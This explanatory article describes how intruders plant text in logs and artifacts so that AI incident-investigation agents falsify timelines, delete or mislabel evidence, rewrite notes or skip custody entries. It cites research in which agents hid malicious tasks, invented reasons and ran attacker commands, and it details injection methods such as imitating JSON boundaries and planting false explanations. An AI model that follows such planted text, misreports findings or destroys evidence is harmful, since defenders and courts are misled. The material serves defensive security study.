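# Tampering with the incident record by a manipulated AI investigation agent

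## The incident record and the AI agents that write to it

An incident record is everything an organisation keeps about one investigation of a suspected computer intrusion: the evidence, the timeline of events, the investigators' notes and labels, and the logs of who handled what. Managers rely on it to decide which machines to shut off, and it may later go to insurers, regulators or a court. Until recently, people wrote almost all of the parts that call for judgement. Security teams now give some of that work to AI agents, which collect evidence, read it and record what they find. Much of what these agents read comes from the intruder, who can leave any text in the file names, scripts and log fields of a compromised machine. An agent's language model may mistake this text for instructions, which can lead the agent to damage the record of the attack it is investigating.

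### Who writes the record

A security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them, usually does this work. Its log search system, called a SIEM (security information and event management), gathers log entries from servers, firewalls and applications into one place, where analysts search them and automatic rules raise alerts. Endpoint tools run on individual laptops and servers, record what programs do there, and let an analyst fetch files or memory remotely. Case management software holds the file on each incident, with its tasks, notes, attachments and status.

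Most investigations begin with something that software wrote before anyone suspected an attack. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey for the security training organisation SANS, asked SOC staff what triggers a response from their team. Endpoint alerts came first at 86%, followed by automatic SIEM alerts at 78% and user reports at 77%. Deliberate hunting for intruders was at 63%. The investigation then adds several more layers to the record that software began.

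| Layer | What it holds | Who normally writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Original telemetry | Log entries and endpoint events as the systems produced them | Servers, firewalls and endpoint tools, usually before a case exists |
| Collected artifacts | Items of evidence copied for the case, such as a memory image, a log export or a file | An analyst or an agent, through a collection tool |
| Custody log | Who or what collected, copied, opened or moved each artifact, and when | Whoever handles the artifact, or the collection tool on their behalf |
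| Timeline | Events in order, each with a time and a source | An analyst or an agent |
| Notes and labels | Working theories, decisions, and tags such as "malicious" or "benign" | An analyst or an agent |
| Agent log | The agent's prompts, tool calls and results | The harness, the software that runs the agent's model |

The upper layers depend on the lower ones. A timeline entry is a claim about an artifact, and an artifact is a copy of something that existed on a machine. If someone changes a label from "malicious" to "benign", a colleague can go back to the memory image and correct it. Losing the memory image is worse, because a computer's memory changes constantly and nobody can take the same image again. Telemetry is also temporary, since most organisations delete old logs to save space. The custody log supports the chain of custody, the documented history that lets an outsider trust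 that an artifact is what the investigators say it is.

### What an investigation agent does

An investigation agent is a language model that uses tools to collect and read evidence and to write to the incident record. The model can only produce text, so a program called the harness turns that text into action, in a loop. The harness first sends the model the task and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and gives its inputs. The harness runs the tool and adds the output to the model's input, and the model then produces another call. This repeats until the model writes a final report. The agent therefore receives all its information about the case as text, and every action passes through the harness, so the harness is the usual place to keep the agent log.

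Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic launched in November 2024. Before MCP, developers had to write separate code to connect each model to each tool. With MCP, a small program in front of the tool lists what the tool can do and what inputs it needs, and any harness that supports the protocol can find and call the tool. The tool might be a parser that only reads a memory image, or a function that adds or deletes case notes.

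Protocol SIFT, an experimental project at SANS, is a well-documented example. Its creator, Rob Lee, built the SIFT Workstation, a free collection of forensic software, in 2007. According to Lee's *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, the newer project runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the workstation's terminal and connects it through MCP to more than 200 forensic tools, so the analyst no longer has to remember the exact command for each one. When asked to look for hidden processes in a memory image, the agent runs two tools side by side. One lists the programs that the operating system reports as running, and the other scans the memory for traces of any program. A program that appears only in the second list is probably hidden. The agent then checks that program's network connections, looks for injected code and saves a copy for closer study. Lee says this takes 12 minutes, compared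 with 90 by hand. When a tool fails, the harness makes the model read the error and try another approach until it either finishes or reports what is blocking it.

Lee worries mainly about fabrication, since language models sometimes state things that are not there. Protocol SIFT therefore requires conventional forensic tools to generate the evidence, while the model only chooses which tools to run and interprets their output. The model may not "summarise" raw bytes on its own. Each step leaves a log entry with the model version, the prompt, the tool and the tool's raw output, so that an analyst can check the agent's account against that output. These measures are a sensible guard against fabrication but do much less about planted text, because an accurate tool will reproduce whatever an intruder wrote.

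AI agents appeal to investigators because they are fast. According to SANS, an intruder can now go from first entry to full control of a company's network in eight minutes. In a keynote at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event, Lee had Protocol SIFT investigate a compromised computer from start to finish in 14 minutes. SANS compares this with a day of an analyst's work, while the abstract of Lee's talk gives three days, so the speed-up is large but only roughly known. Lee also tried the system in class with over 40 students and found that about two-thirds reached findings meaningfully faster. The others struggled with the change because they had spent ten years or more learning to type the commands themselves.

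Lee's article advertises "court-admissible evidence" in its subtitle, but SANS's official position is that nobody has validated Protocol SIFT for forensic soundness, that it is not admissible in court, and that a trained investigator must validate and interpret whatever it produces. The keynote demonstration began with a two-word prompt, apparently "Find Evil". In its *User Guide* for Valhuntir, a similar platform, AppliedIR warns that an agent given only those two words will probably hallucinate, and tells analysts to guide the work and review every decision.

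### How widely teams use them

Estimates of adoption in late 2026 vary widely depending on who did the counting and what they counted. The highest recent figure for AI agents specifically comes from a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells them. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reported in November that 39% of respondents to that survey used AI for autonomous investigations. The survey also helps explain the demand, since respondents' teams never investigated 55% of their security alerts and only 2% of organisations fully investigated all of them.

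A month earlier, *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported that only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI, according to research by the threat intelligence company Flashpoint. The figure is higher when pilots are included. *Can businesses trust autonomous AI to defend them from cyber threats?* (Sandle, 2026), also drawing on Flashpoint, reported that almost half of organisations were using or piloting AI agents in threat intelligence, a related but different task.

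SANS (2026) polled 536 practitioners for its annual AI survey, published in July. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that incident investigation was the most common use of AI in security work, at 47%, and that forensic investigation stood at 35%. But these figures cover AI of every sort, including an analyst pasting a log into a chatbot, and only 7% of those using AI called their deployment fully autonomous. About two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. The lowest estimate, 1% to 5% market penetration for stand-alone SOC agents, comes from the research firm Gartner and is cited on the blog of Dropzone AI, which sells such agents.

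AI probably now assists with a large share of investigations, mostly through products that teams already owned, while far fewer teams seem to let an agent handle a case by itself. Some of this use is informal. Crowley found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning tools but only 36% had made them part of a defined SOC workflow. Teams without a defined workflow may well have no agreed place for an agent log.

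### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in data a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Language models are vulnerable to it because they receive the developer's rules, the analyst's request and tool output as one sequence of text, whereas a conventional program keeps its code apart from the data it processes. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the rules and the request priority over tool output. That priority is only a learned tendency, and how often it fails depends on the model, the harness and the attacker's skill.

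The attacker does not need access to the agent, only the ability to write text where the agent will look. An investigation agent looks in the places an intruder has been, and it cannot refuse to read hostile text there because its job is to read what intruders leave behind.

### The confused deputy

Injection is dangerous mainly because of what the agent's account allows it to do. In computer security this is known as the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks the authority to do something tricks a program that legitimately has it into acting for them. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier, with some inessential details changed.

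Hardy's story takes place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates source code into something the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. Tymshare's staff had also modified the compiler to record statistics about how people used the programming language in a file called STAT, which was also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX, its home directory.

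SYSX also held BILL, the file with the company's billing information. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's licence and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing information, and Tymshare lost it. Hardy does not say whether the user meant any harm. The compiler, the original confused deputy, destroyed a record by using its own right to write to BILL on behalf of a user who never had that right.

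Hardy finds the obvious repairs inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output into SYSX, but some users might have good reason to send output there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one arrived. Hardy attributes the underlying fault to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who runs it. It "has no way to keep them apart". Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose which authority to use for each file it opened, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for BILL could not direct output there.

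An investigation agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The security team gives it an account that can write to the incident record, and the intruder, who has no such account, supplies part of what it reads. The agent's case is harder because it receives the analyst's requests and the intruder's text in the same stream and has to tell them apart. Tymshare's user supplied a file name in a slot meant for file names, so a better-designed compiler could always have identified whose request it was carrying out. Asking the model to state on whose authority it is acting helps less than it would with a compiler, because the planted text can influence the answer. Withholding permissions from the agent is safer, since no text can make it use permissions it does not have.

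### An example case

An invented intrusion shows how these pieces fit together. At 02:14 someone logs on to a company's file server with a stolen account. At 02:21 the intruder creates a scheduled task, an entry that tells the operating system to run a given program at set times. At 03:05 the server sends 40 GB of data to an outside address. The transfer sets off an alert, and at 03:30 the company's investigation agent opens a case and collects three artifacts:

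- **E1** is the listing of scheduled tasks on the server, including the one from 02:21. Whoever creates a task can fill in a free-text description, and the intruder has used that field for text aimed at any AI system that reads it.
- **E2** is a memory image of the server, which captures the programs running and the network connections open at the moment of collection.
- **E3** is the firewall log, which shows the 40 GB leaving at 03:05.

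The 02:14 logon appears in none of the three. It is in the server's security log and the SIEM's copy of that log, so the agent has to search the original telemetry to find it. A correct timeline would list the logon, the scheduled task and the transfer in that order, each with its source. The agent writes to the case through a single service account. That account can add and change entries in the timeline, the notes and labels, and the custody log, and it can write to the folder that holds the artifacts. The harness keeps the agent log.

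## What counts as tampering, and the four forms it takes

A manipulated agent tampers with the incident record when an attacker's input causes it to use its own valid permissions to change the record, or leave a gap in it, in a way that misstates what happened or what was done. In the example case, the intruder's text in E1 might cause the agent to change the time of first access in the timeline from 02:14 to 03:00. The new time is false, but the agent's account had the right to make the change.

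A gap counts as tampering because a record can also mislead by omission. If the agent copies E3 without recording it in the custody log, every entry remains true, but a reader will assume that nobody made a copy. The definition includes "what was done" because the record describes the investigation as well as the intrusion, and an attacker can gain from a false account of either.

The condition about valid permissions separates tampering from breaking into the case software. StrangeBee, which makes the case management platform TheHive, offers an MCP connector that lets AI agents read and update cases. According to StrangeBee's *TheHive MCP Server*, the connector works within the permissions of the user account that the customer configures and adds no privileges. An agent therefore cannot open a case that its account may not see, but it can still write a false time into a case that its account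 may edit, because the software checks who is writing and cannot check whether the entry is true.

In everyday and legal use, "tampering" usually implies that the person making the change intends to deceive. Here the intruder has that intent, and the agent making the change need not share it.

### Its place in anti-forensics

Anti-forensics is any attempt to obstruct the forensic analysis of computers. In July 2002, a writer known as the Grugq gave an early definition in the hacker magazine Phrack, describing it as removing or hiding evidence to make an investigation less effective. According to nighty (2004) in *anti-forensic*, a post to a forensic mailing list, the article also covered flaws in forensic tools, particularly The Coroner's Toolkit.

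The Phrack definition covers only some of what a manipulated agent can do. Deleting E2 removes evidence, and tagging E1 as a harmless test arguably hides it. But changing 02:14 to 03:00 replaces a true time with a false one, which is neither removal nor hiding.

Marcus Rogers, in *Anti-Forensics*, a set of slides from Purdue University, gave a broader definition. It covers attempts to reduce the existence, amount or quality of evidence from a crime scene, and attempts to make that evidence difficult or impossible to examine. Rogers divided these attempts into four categories:

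- **Data hiding** puts data where investigators are unlikely to look, such as unused areas of a disk.
- **Artifact wiping** destroys files or other traces.
- **Trail obfuscation** misleads investigators about what happened, for example with false timestamps.
- **Attacks on the forensic process or tools** target the investigators' methods and software.

Tampering by an agent is mainly an attack on the process and tools, because the intruder reaches the record only through the agent. The result can also be artifact wiping, if the agent deletes E2, or trail obfuscation, if it changes the time of first access. Data hiding is a poor fit, because the intruder's text has no effect unless it is where the agent will read it.

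Rogers listed several attacks on tools, including compression bombs, which are small archives that expand to an enormous size and overwhelm the program that opens them. Such attacks mostly make a tool crash or miss something. An investigation agent can also write to the case, so an attack on it can produce false entries. Rogers warned that "the more automated the tool the more susceptible it is to attack" and advised investigators not to automate everything by default.

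*SoK* (Schneider, Ramming and colleagues, 2026) reviews 123 papers on anti-forensics and compares earlier definitions. One of these, from Harris (2006), covers any attempt to make evidence less available or less useful to the forensic process. It includes counterfeiting evidence as a separate category, and a false timeline entry fits well in that category.

Falsifying or manipulating data was the most common technique in the review, appearing in 42 papers. Attacks on forensic tools or methods appeared in 25. Schneider and colleagues consider tools and the forensic process arguably the most critical targets, since an attack on one automated tool can affect the analysis of many devices. But they found no papers on anti-forensics against AI that investigators use. Their search ended in July 2024, four months before the launch of MCP, so the lack of papers is weak evidence of how serious the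 problem is now.

### How it differs from log wiping, errors and wrong verdicts

Intruders have long damaged evidence themselves. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques. Its entry *Indicator Removal* (2017, last revised in May 2026) describes intruders who delete or alter selected traces and leave enough behind for the system to look normal. One example is the hacking group APT5, which used a utility named THINBLOOD to clear log files on devices that provide remote access to company networks.

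To wipe logs, an intruder needs access to where they are stored. In the example case, the stolen account might let the intruder delete the 02:14 logon from the file server's own security log, but the SIEM's copy would survive. MITRE therefore recommends forwarding events to a separate log server with as little delay as possible. A manipulated agent works on the defenders' side, so it can get around this defence by writing a false time into the timeline that everyone reads, without touching the SIEM's copy. An intruder could also both delete the server's log entry and manipulate the agent, which would leave the SIEM's copy as the only accurate record of the logon.

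Honest errors are harder to distinguish from tampering because they can produce exactly the same entry. A language model can misread or invent a timestamp without any outside influence. The cause still affects what the team should do next. A misread timestamp may be an isolated mistake, but an agent that has followed an intruder's text once may have kept doing so for the rest of the session, and its false entries will probably favour the intruder.

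Someone who finds 03:00 in the timeline usually cannot tell which of these happened. The team can test this by running the agent again on the same artifacts, with and without the text in E1's description field. They need to run each version several times, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. If the wrong time appears only when the text is present, the text is probably the cause. Until someone has established the cause, "suspected tampering" is the more accurate term.

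A wrong verdict becomes tampering only when the agent saves it to the incident record. Suppose the planted text convinces the model that the scheduled task is harmless, and the agent says so when an analyst asks. That answer could lead to a bad decision, but the timeline, evidence and notes are unchanged, so a colleague who reads them can still reach the right conclusion. If the agent saves its verdict to the case as a label or a note, the record contains a false account of what happened. This happens easily in practice because many agents save their conclusions automatically.

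### What case software lets an agent do

The damage an agent can do depends on its account and on the connector between it and the case software. Two connectors for TheHive show how much connectors can vary.

According to StrangeBee's *TheHive MCP is now generally available*, the company's own connector is read-only by default, and customers can choose which tools the agent may call and what data it can reach. The connector tags user-entered text to help the model distinguish case data from instructions. It requires confirmation for destructive actions and refuses them if the confirmation step cannot be completed. Before each release, StrangeBee plants hidden instructions in descriptions, comments and observables, TheHive's term for pieces of evidence such as suspicious email addresses or file names. Some of these instructions direct the model to delete evidence. To pass, the model must ignore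 them and warn the analyst. StrangeBee recommends six models based on its tests but says that the measures reduce the risk without eliminating it.

The integration company Boomi offers another connector with a much wider set of actions. Its 35 tools include seven that update items in TheHive and seven that delete them. If its account has the necessary permissions, an agent can change or remove alerts, cases, comments, observables, tasks, task logs and case pages. The connector has no tool for the custom events on a case timeline, so an agent using only this connector would have more power over the notes than over the timeline.

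Elastic also has a connector that lets agents create, search and manage cases. Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* suggests that, after updating a case, an agent can fetch it again to verify the result. This shows whether the change took effect, but not whether the entry is true.

An account can sometimes trigger actions that it lacks permission to perform itself. In Cortex XSOAR, a security automation platform, administrators can stop a user from running commands marked as potentially harmful. Palo Alto Networks' *Role based permissions in Cortex XSOAR* explains that this restriction does not affect playbooks, the platform's automated procedures, because they run under a separate user called DBot. An agent that cannot run a restricted command might still be able to start a playbook that contains it. DBot would then be a second confused deputy, acting for an agent that is already acting for the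 intruder.

### The four forms

An agent can tamper with the incident record by editing the timeline, deleting or mislabeling evidence, rewriting notes, or skipping a custody entry. Each form uses a different permission and undermines a different decision.

| Form | In the example case | Permission the agent uses | Decision it corrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the timeline | First access moves from 02:14 to 03:00 | Changing timeline entries | Which events belong to the intrusion |
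| Deleting or mislabelling evidence | E2 disappears, or E1 gets the tag "harmless test" | Writing to the artifact folder, or changing labels | What to look for on other machines, or whether to remove the scheduled task |
| Rewriting notes | A warning about the scheduled task becomes an all-clear | Changing notes | Whether to put the server back online |
| Skipping a custody entry | The agent copies E3 and logs nothing | Reading E3 and saving a copy | Whether to rely on E3 as evidence |

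### Editing the timeline

Investigators use the time of first access to decide how far back to look. If a 46-minute change to one entry moves that time to 03:00, a scheduled task from 02:21 would appear to be part of the server's normal setup. The team would then disable the stolen account and block the outside address but leave the task in place. The task would run the intruder's program again at its next set time, which could let the intruder back in.

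The trace left by changing an event's time depends on the software. In TheHive, users choose a custom event's date when they create it and cannot modify the event afterwards, according to StrangeBee's *Add a Custom Event to a Case Timeline*. To change the time, an agent would have to delete the event and create another. StrangeBee's *Delete a Custom Event from a Case Timeline* describes deletion as selecting the event and pressing OK. This replacement should leave both a deletion and a creation in TheHive's audit log, which is more conspicuous than a single edit.

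Other products handle timeline entries differently. In DFIRe, a case management tool for digital forensics, users can hide most events. Hidden events stay in the database, and the timeline shows how many there are. Trend Micro lets users delete selected elements of an investigation timeline or all of them at once. In ThreatConnect, another case platform, a standard user can create events and edit their own, but only an organisation administrator can delete events or edit those of other users, according to ThreatConnect's *Timeline Events*. This would protect colleagues' entries from a manipulated agent, but not the entries the agent wrote itself, which make up most of the timeline in the example case.

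Edit histories also fail if the agent never enters the correct time. If it reads the planted text before writing the first-access entry, it may enter 03:00 from the start, and the history will show only an ordinary new entry. The software is unlikely to detect the error because it relies on whoever writes the entry to supply the time of the event. For example, a script in Velociraptor, a tool for investigating endpoints, adds entries to the case platform DFIR-IRIS and supplies the time, title, description and raw event for each.

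For every timeline record, Palo Alto Networks' Cortex products store the time the event occurred and the time someone added the record. The entry time helps to reconstruct the investigation, but it cannot show that the event time is wrong, since investigators add almost every entry after the event.

Comparing the entry with its source is the reliable way to check it. In the example case, the agent's account cannot write to the SIEM, so if the company still has the SIEM's copy of the security log, that copy should still show the logon at 02:14. Some timeline tools make this comparison easier because they can show an interpretation together with its source. Google's *Timesketch*, a free program for shared timeline analysis, lets investigators add comments, tags and stars to raw events.

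However, an agent's account may be able to delete those raw events too. *Timesketch API*, a page in the documentation for the forensic collection tool artemis, warns that Timesketch has very limited support for account permissions. Anyone who obtains the credentials artemis uses to upload data can also delete what it uploaded. An investigation agent with an upload account could do the same.

### Deleting or mislabelling evidence

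Deleting E2, the memory image, does the most lasting damage in the example case. The team cannot take the image again, and it may be the only artifact that shows which program the intruder ran and which other machines that program was connected to. Without it, the team may not know what to search for elsewhere in the network. The remaining evidence gives a false picture of what the server was doing, so the deletion counts as tampering even if a log correctly shows which account deleted the image.

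The agent needs no special right to delete. On Linux and similar systems, permission to write to a folder normally includes permission to delete files from it. Case software can have the same weakness. StrangeBee's *How to Remove an Observable* lists a single permission, manageObservable, for removing an observable from a case in TheHive. Its *Add an Observable to a Case from TheHive Portal* lists the same permission for adding one through the portal, a separate interface for outside users. Portal users can't edit or delete an observable afterwards, but only because the portal has no option to do so. An agent that connects another way would not face that restriction.

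The automation company Torq separates the rights to read, write and delete observables, so an agent can be given permission to add evidence but not to remove it. The separation is useful because deleting an observable removes it from the workspace and detaches it from every case that refers to it, which means one tool call could damage several investigations.

LogRhythm, a SIEM with case management, makes deletion less final. According to LogRhythm's *Delete Logs, Alarms, and Files from Case Evidence*, the case history shows who deleted an item and when, and system administrators can still retrieve deleted files from the database. Collaborators can delete only evidence they added themselves. This rule is sensible for a human team, but an agent that collects all the evidence would be allowed to delete all of it.

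In the example case, an analyst can find evidence of the deletion by comparing the custody log, which lists E2, with the folder, which does not contain it. But the agent can also change the custody log, so a careful analyst would check the agent log too, where the harness should have recorded the collection of E2 and its later deletion.

Mislabelling leaves the artifact itself unchanged. If the agent tags E1 "harmless test", the listing still shows the task from 02:21, but analysts often use labels to decide what to open. A colleague who searches the case for suspicious items will not find E1, and the task may stay on the server.

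StrangeBee's *About Audit Logs* states that TheHive has logged changes to tags and custom fields only since version 5.5.9. On earlier versions, an agent could change a tag without leaving an entry in the audit log, so investigators would have to rely on the agent log. To check whether the tag is accurate, an analyst can read E1 with the tag hidden and ask the server's administrators whether any of them scheduled a test for 02:21.

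### Rewriting notes

Analysts use notes to pass their reasoning from one shift to the next. Suppose that at 03:50 the on-call analyst writes that the scheduled task may let the intruder back in and that the server must stay offline. The agent later changes the note to say that the task belongs to a backup test and that the server can go back into service. The morning shift reads the note and reconnects the server. The evidence that contradicts the altered note is still intact, but the morning shift had no reason to look at it again.

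Audit logs can reveal the change, some more easily than others. An entry in TheHive's log records the user, the time, the fields that changed and their new values. StrangeBee's example of an ordinary status change shows the new status but not the old one, so a reader would have to find the old status in an earlier entry. DFIRe's *System Audit Log* records the old and new values of each modified field in the same entry, so a reviewer can see from that entry alone that a warning was changed to an all-clear.

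Both logs show which account made a change, but that may not show who wrote it. A reviewer can list every note the agent has changed if it works through its own service account, but if it uses the analyst's account, its edits will appear as the analyst's.

Checking a note is harder than checking a time. The 02:14 logon is in the security log, but the analyst's suspicion about the task existed only in the analyst's head and in the note. The best check is to recover the earlier version and ask the author about it. If the agent wrote the original note, the first wording probably survives only in the case history and the agent log.

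### Skipping a custody entry

In the fourth form, the agent copies E3, the firewall log, to another folder without recording the copy in the custody log. The existing record is unchanged. The agent needs permission to read the file and save the copy, but it needs no rights over the custody log, so revoking its rights over that log would not prevent the omission.

E3 is the only one of the three artifacts that shows 40 GB leaving the network. If an unrecorded copy turns up later, nobody can say with confidence who made it or whether the analysts worked from the original. An insurer or an opposing lawyer could then question E3 even if both files are identical, which would benefit the intruder without any change to E3.

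Software that protects custody entries offers limited help here. In DFIRe, nobody can edit or delete a custody transfer, and corrections require explanatory notes. DFIRe also requires the person handing over an item to match the current custodian in the log. This would expose some missing entries. If the agent passed E3 to an analyst without logging the transfer, the analyst could not log the next one, because DFIRe would still list the agent as custodian. The check would not detect an unlogged copy, because the original never changes hands.

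The omission leaves traces outside the custody log. The copy of E3 exists, the harness should have recorded the tool call that created it in the agent log, and the storage system may have logged who opened E3. An analyst can compare these traces with the custody log to find actions that have no entry. If the storage system does not log access and somebody has since deleted the copy, the agent log is the only trace. Even a confirmed gap does not prove manipulation, because agents also forget steps without being told to skip them.

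### Hard cases

Tampering and ordinary changes can look alike. Suppose the agent leaves all the evidence and earlier entries intact but adds a note that summarises the whole incident as a backup test. If the intruder's text prompted the note, this is tampering, because an addition is a change to the record and this one misstates what happened. An append-only store would accept the note like any other.

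A false summary can do a lot of harm because people read summaries first. In a demonstration of its connector, StrangeBee had an AI assistant run 14 analysis tools on an internet address, summarise their reports and save the summary in the observable's description. The full reports remained available, but the summary was meant to spare analysts from reading them.

A true correction that overwrites an old entry is not tampering. If the agent first records the scheduled task's time as 02:12 and later replaces it with the correct 02:21, the record becomes more accurate. Overwriting is still bad practice, because someone may have made a decision based on the old time, and that decision will now be hard to explain. It is better to add the correction as a new entry and keep the old one. The definition also excludes a true correction prompted by the intruder's text, since nothing in the record is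 false. But the agent has followed an intruder's instruction, so the team should check everything else it wrote.

Whether a merge counts as tampering depends on what the agent merges. StrangeBee's connector can merge alerts or cases in a single request, which is helpful when two alerts about the file server have opened two cases. If planted text leads the agent to merge the file server case into an unrelated phishing investigation, two incidents appear as one in the record, and analysts may overlook the more serious one. This is tampering even if every note and artifact survives. TheHive logs a merge as its own type of action, so a reviewer can find it easily but still has to compare the two cases to see whether they belonged together.

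Deleting a supposed duplicate is much riskier. Boomi's suggested prompts for its connector include a request to delete a duplicate case. StrangeBee's *Delete a Case* recommends closing duplicates instead, because nobody, including StrangeBee's support staff, can recover a deleted case.

"Because of an attacker's input" means here that the input changed what the agent would otherwise have done under the team's instructions. Routine quarantine therefore doesn't count as tampering. Suppose an endpoint tool recognises the program that the scheduled task runs and deletes it before the agent can take a copy. The attacker's input loosely caused the deletion, since the intruder put the file there, but the tool applied a rule that the security team had chosen in advance, and the agent played no part. The deletion would be tampering if the team's rule was to save a sample first and planted text led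 the agent to delete the file without saving or mentioning it.

Converting time zones can make a correct timeline look altered. Systems often log events in different zones, and an agent may convert them all to UTC, the international reference time. If the company's clocks are one hour ahead of UTC, the 02:14 logon becomes 01:14 UTC. This is the same moment, so the entry is still true as long as it states the zone. A program that checks the timeline against the logs has to account for time zones, or it will flag every converted entry as false.

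A partial conversion is more serious. If the agent converts the logon time but leaves the transfer at 03:05, the interval between them appears to grow from 51 minutes to an hour and 51 minutes. This is an ordinary mistake unless the intruder's text in E1 led to it, in which case it is tampering. The timeline would be the same in both cases, so a reviewer would have to check the agent log to see what the model had read before it made the change.

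## How an attacker's text can become a change to the record

To damage the record, an intruder's text must enter a log field or artifact, survive collection, reach the model and affect what the model concludes or does. The agent must then save the result to the case. Researchers have demonstrated most of these steps on security agents, but usually on different agents, and they have the least evidence for the final step, saving the result.

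### From a log field to the model

An outsider can write to many logs without breaking in. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, list six log fields that a remote attacker can fill, including the web address in a request, the browser name sent with it and the username in a failed login. A server usually records these values even when it rejects the request.

Some fields hold more text than their documentation suggests. A consultant at the security company LevelBlue had read that Windows limits usernames to 20 characters, and tried to log in with a username and a domain name of 120 characters each. According to LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, Windows stored all 240 characters in its record of the failed login. Microsoft decided that the issue did not need immediate attention.

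Attackers don't need to know which fields a system logs, because they can try all of them. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes AIOpsDoom, a tool that sends a website requests designed to fail, because applications tend to log failed requests together with the input that caused the failure. In a run against a test social network, the tool sent 120 requests and left the attacker's text in 29 log entries or other monitoring records.

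Collection rarely removes such text, since a forensic copy is supposed to be exact, but processing can garble it. In one of the three applications that Pasquini and colleagues attacked, the text survived only inside web addresses, where encoding replaces spaces and punctuation with codes. The attack succeeded 82% of the time there, compared with 92% and 97% in the other two. For *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026, Seymour catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive processing into a real company's production SIEM and tested whether text in each one could steer the agents that read it. The abstract lists suppressed detections, decoy investigations and attacker-directed tool calls as consequences, but gives no success rates.

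The model may also receive text that the analyst never sees. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) call this a perception gap in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*. White text on a white page is invisible in a PDF viewer, but a forensic tool extracts it with the rest of the text and passes it to the model. In the example case, an analyst who skims E1 for task names and times might never look at the description field, but the agent reads the whole listing.

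The harness then adds the tool's output to the model's input, where an attacker can try to make the model treat data as instructions. Nakajima did this with JSON, the structured text format in which MCP returns tool results, in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat Asia 2026. JSON uses brackets and quotation marks to mark where each item starts and ends. Nakajima planted text that imitated the end of one result and the start of another, so the model could treat what followed as a separate message.

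### Orders and false findings

Text that reaches the model can influence it as an order or as a claim. Suppose the text in E1 contains an order to record first access as 03:00. If the model follows the order, it produces a tool call with that time, and the agent's account permits the change. The text could instead contain a claim that an administrator created the task for a backup test. The agent may repeat this as fact in a note. It was going to write a note anyway, so the tool call doesn't look unusual.

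Pasquini and colleagues found false claims much more effective than orders. They attacked agents that diagnose faults in IT systems, a job related to investigating intrusions. The planted text contained a plausible but wrong explanation for an error, followed by a harmful "fix", such as installing an old version of a program with a known security flaw. The researchers combined three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three kinds of harmful fix, and ran each combination five times. The agents proposed the attacker's fix in 90% of the 180 trials.

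The researchers then replaced the false explanation with ten standard prompt injection phrases that ordered the agent to apply the same kind of fix. None succeeded, even in the setup that had been easiest to attack, and in more than half of the runs the agent identified the text as malicious. The false explanations probably worked because they offered what the agent was looking for. Agents also added real details to them. In one run, an agent looked up the web server's exact version and added it to the false diagnosis, which made the diagnosis more convincing to anyone checking it.

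An investigation agent might be harder to fool in this way because it has instructions to look for an intruder. Planted claims also fail in some settings. Breitinger and colleagues cite a test by Thornton (2026) in which comments stating that code had already passed an audit had no significant effect on the verdicts of eight code-review models.

Removing everything an outsider wrote would stop both kinds of text. Pasquini and colleagues built a filter that replaces such text with neutral placeholders, and it blocked every attack when they repeated their tests. The filter removes little that fault diagnosis needs, but investigators need to see what the intruder wrote. In *StateFence*, Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026) tested agents that extract indicators of compromise, the addresses, domains and similar details that identify an attack. With a filter that removes suspicious text, the agents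 recovered only 51% to 75% of the indicators. With no defence, three of the four models recovered at least 97%.

### Hidden findings in a forensic tool

Nakajima's experiment closely resembles the example case. An agent connected to Velociraptor investigated a compromised Windows computer, and the attacker's text was in a scheduled task. Nakajima demonstrated three outcomes:

- **Hide:** The agent reported that it had found no threat, although the malicious task was in its results. In a second version, the text came from the attacker's web server, and the agent read it while looking up a suspicious connection.
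- **Mislead:** The agent flagged a genuine Microsoft Edge update task as suspicious and invented reasons for doing so.
- **Exploit:** The agent used Velociraptor to run the attacker's commands. This gave the attacker a high level of control over the Windows computer and a way into a connected Linux machine. In another demonstration, the agent sent data to an outside service.

The text in the scheduled task only pointed the agent to a second file containing the commands, supposedly as part of the investigation. The agent opened that file itself and followed the commands. Nakajima notes that agents were more likely to recognise an injection when the text told them to run a malicious program directly.

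Nakajima measured success rates only for hiding. The 800 trials covered four models and four ways of asking the agent to check the scheduled tasks, with 50 trials of each combination.

| Type of request | qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | gemini-2.5-flash-lite | gemini-2.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict JSON output | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 72% | 34% |
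| Casual request | 98% | 74% | 88% | 0% |

The attack succeeded much less often under the strict prompt, but its success rate did not always rise as prompts became looser. Against gemini-2.5-flash, the rate peaked at 34% and fell back to 0% with the most casual request. Nakajima attributes the low rates under the strict prompt to its fixed format and objective, which made it harder for the attacker's text to divert the agent.

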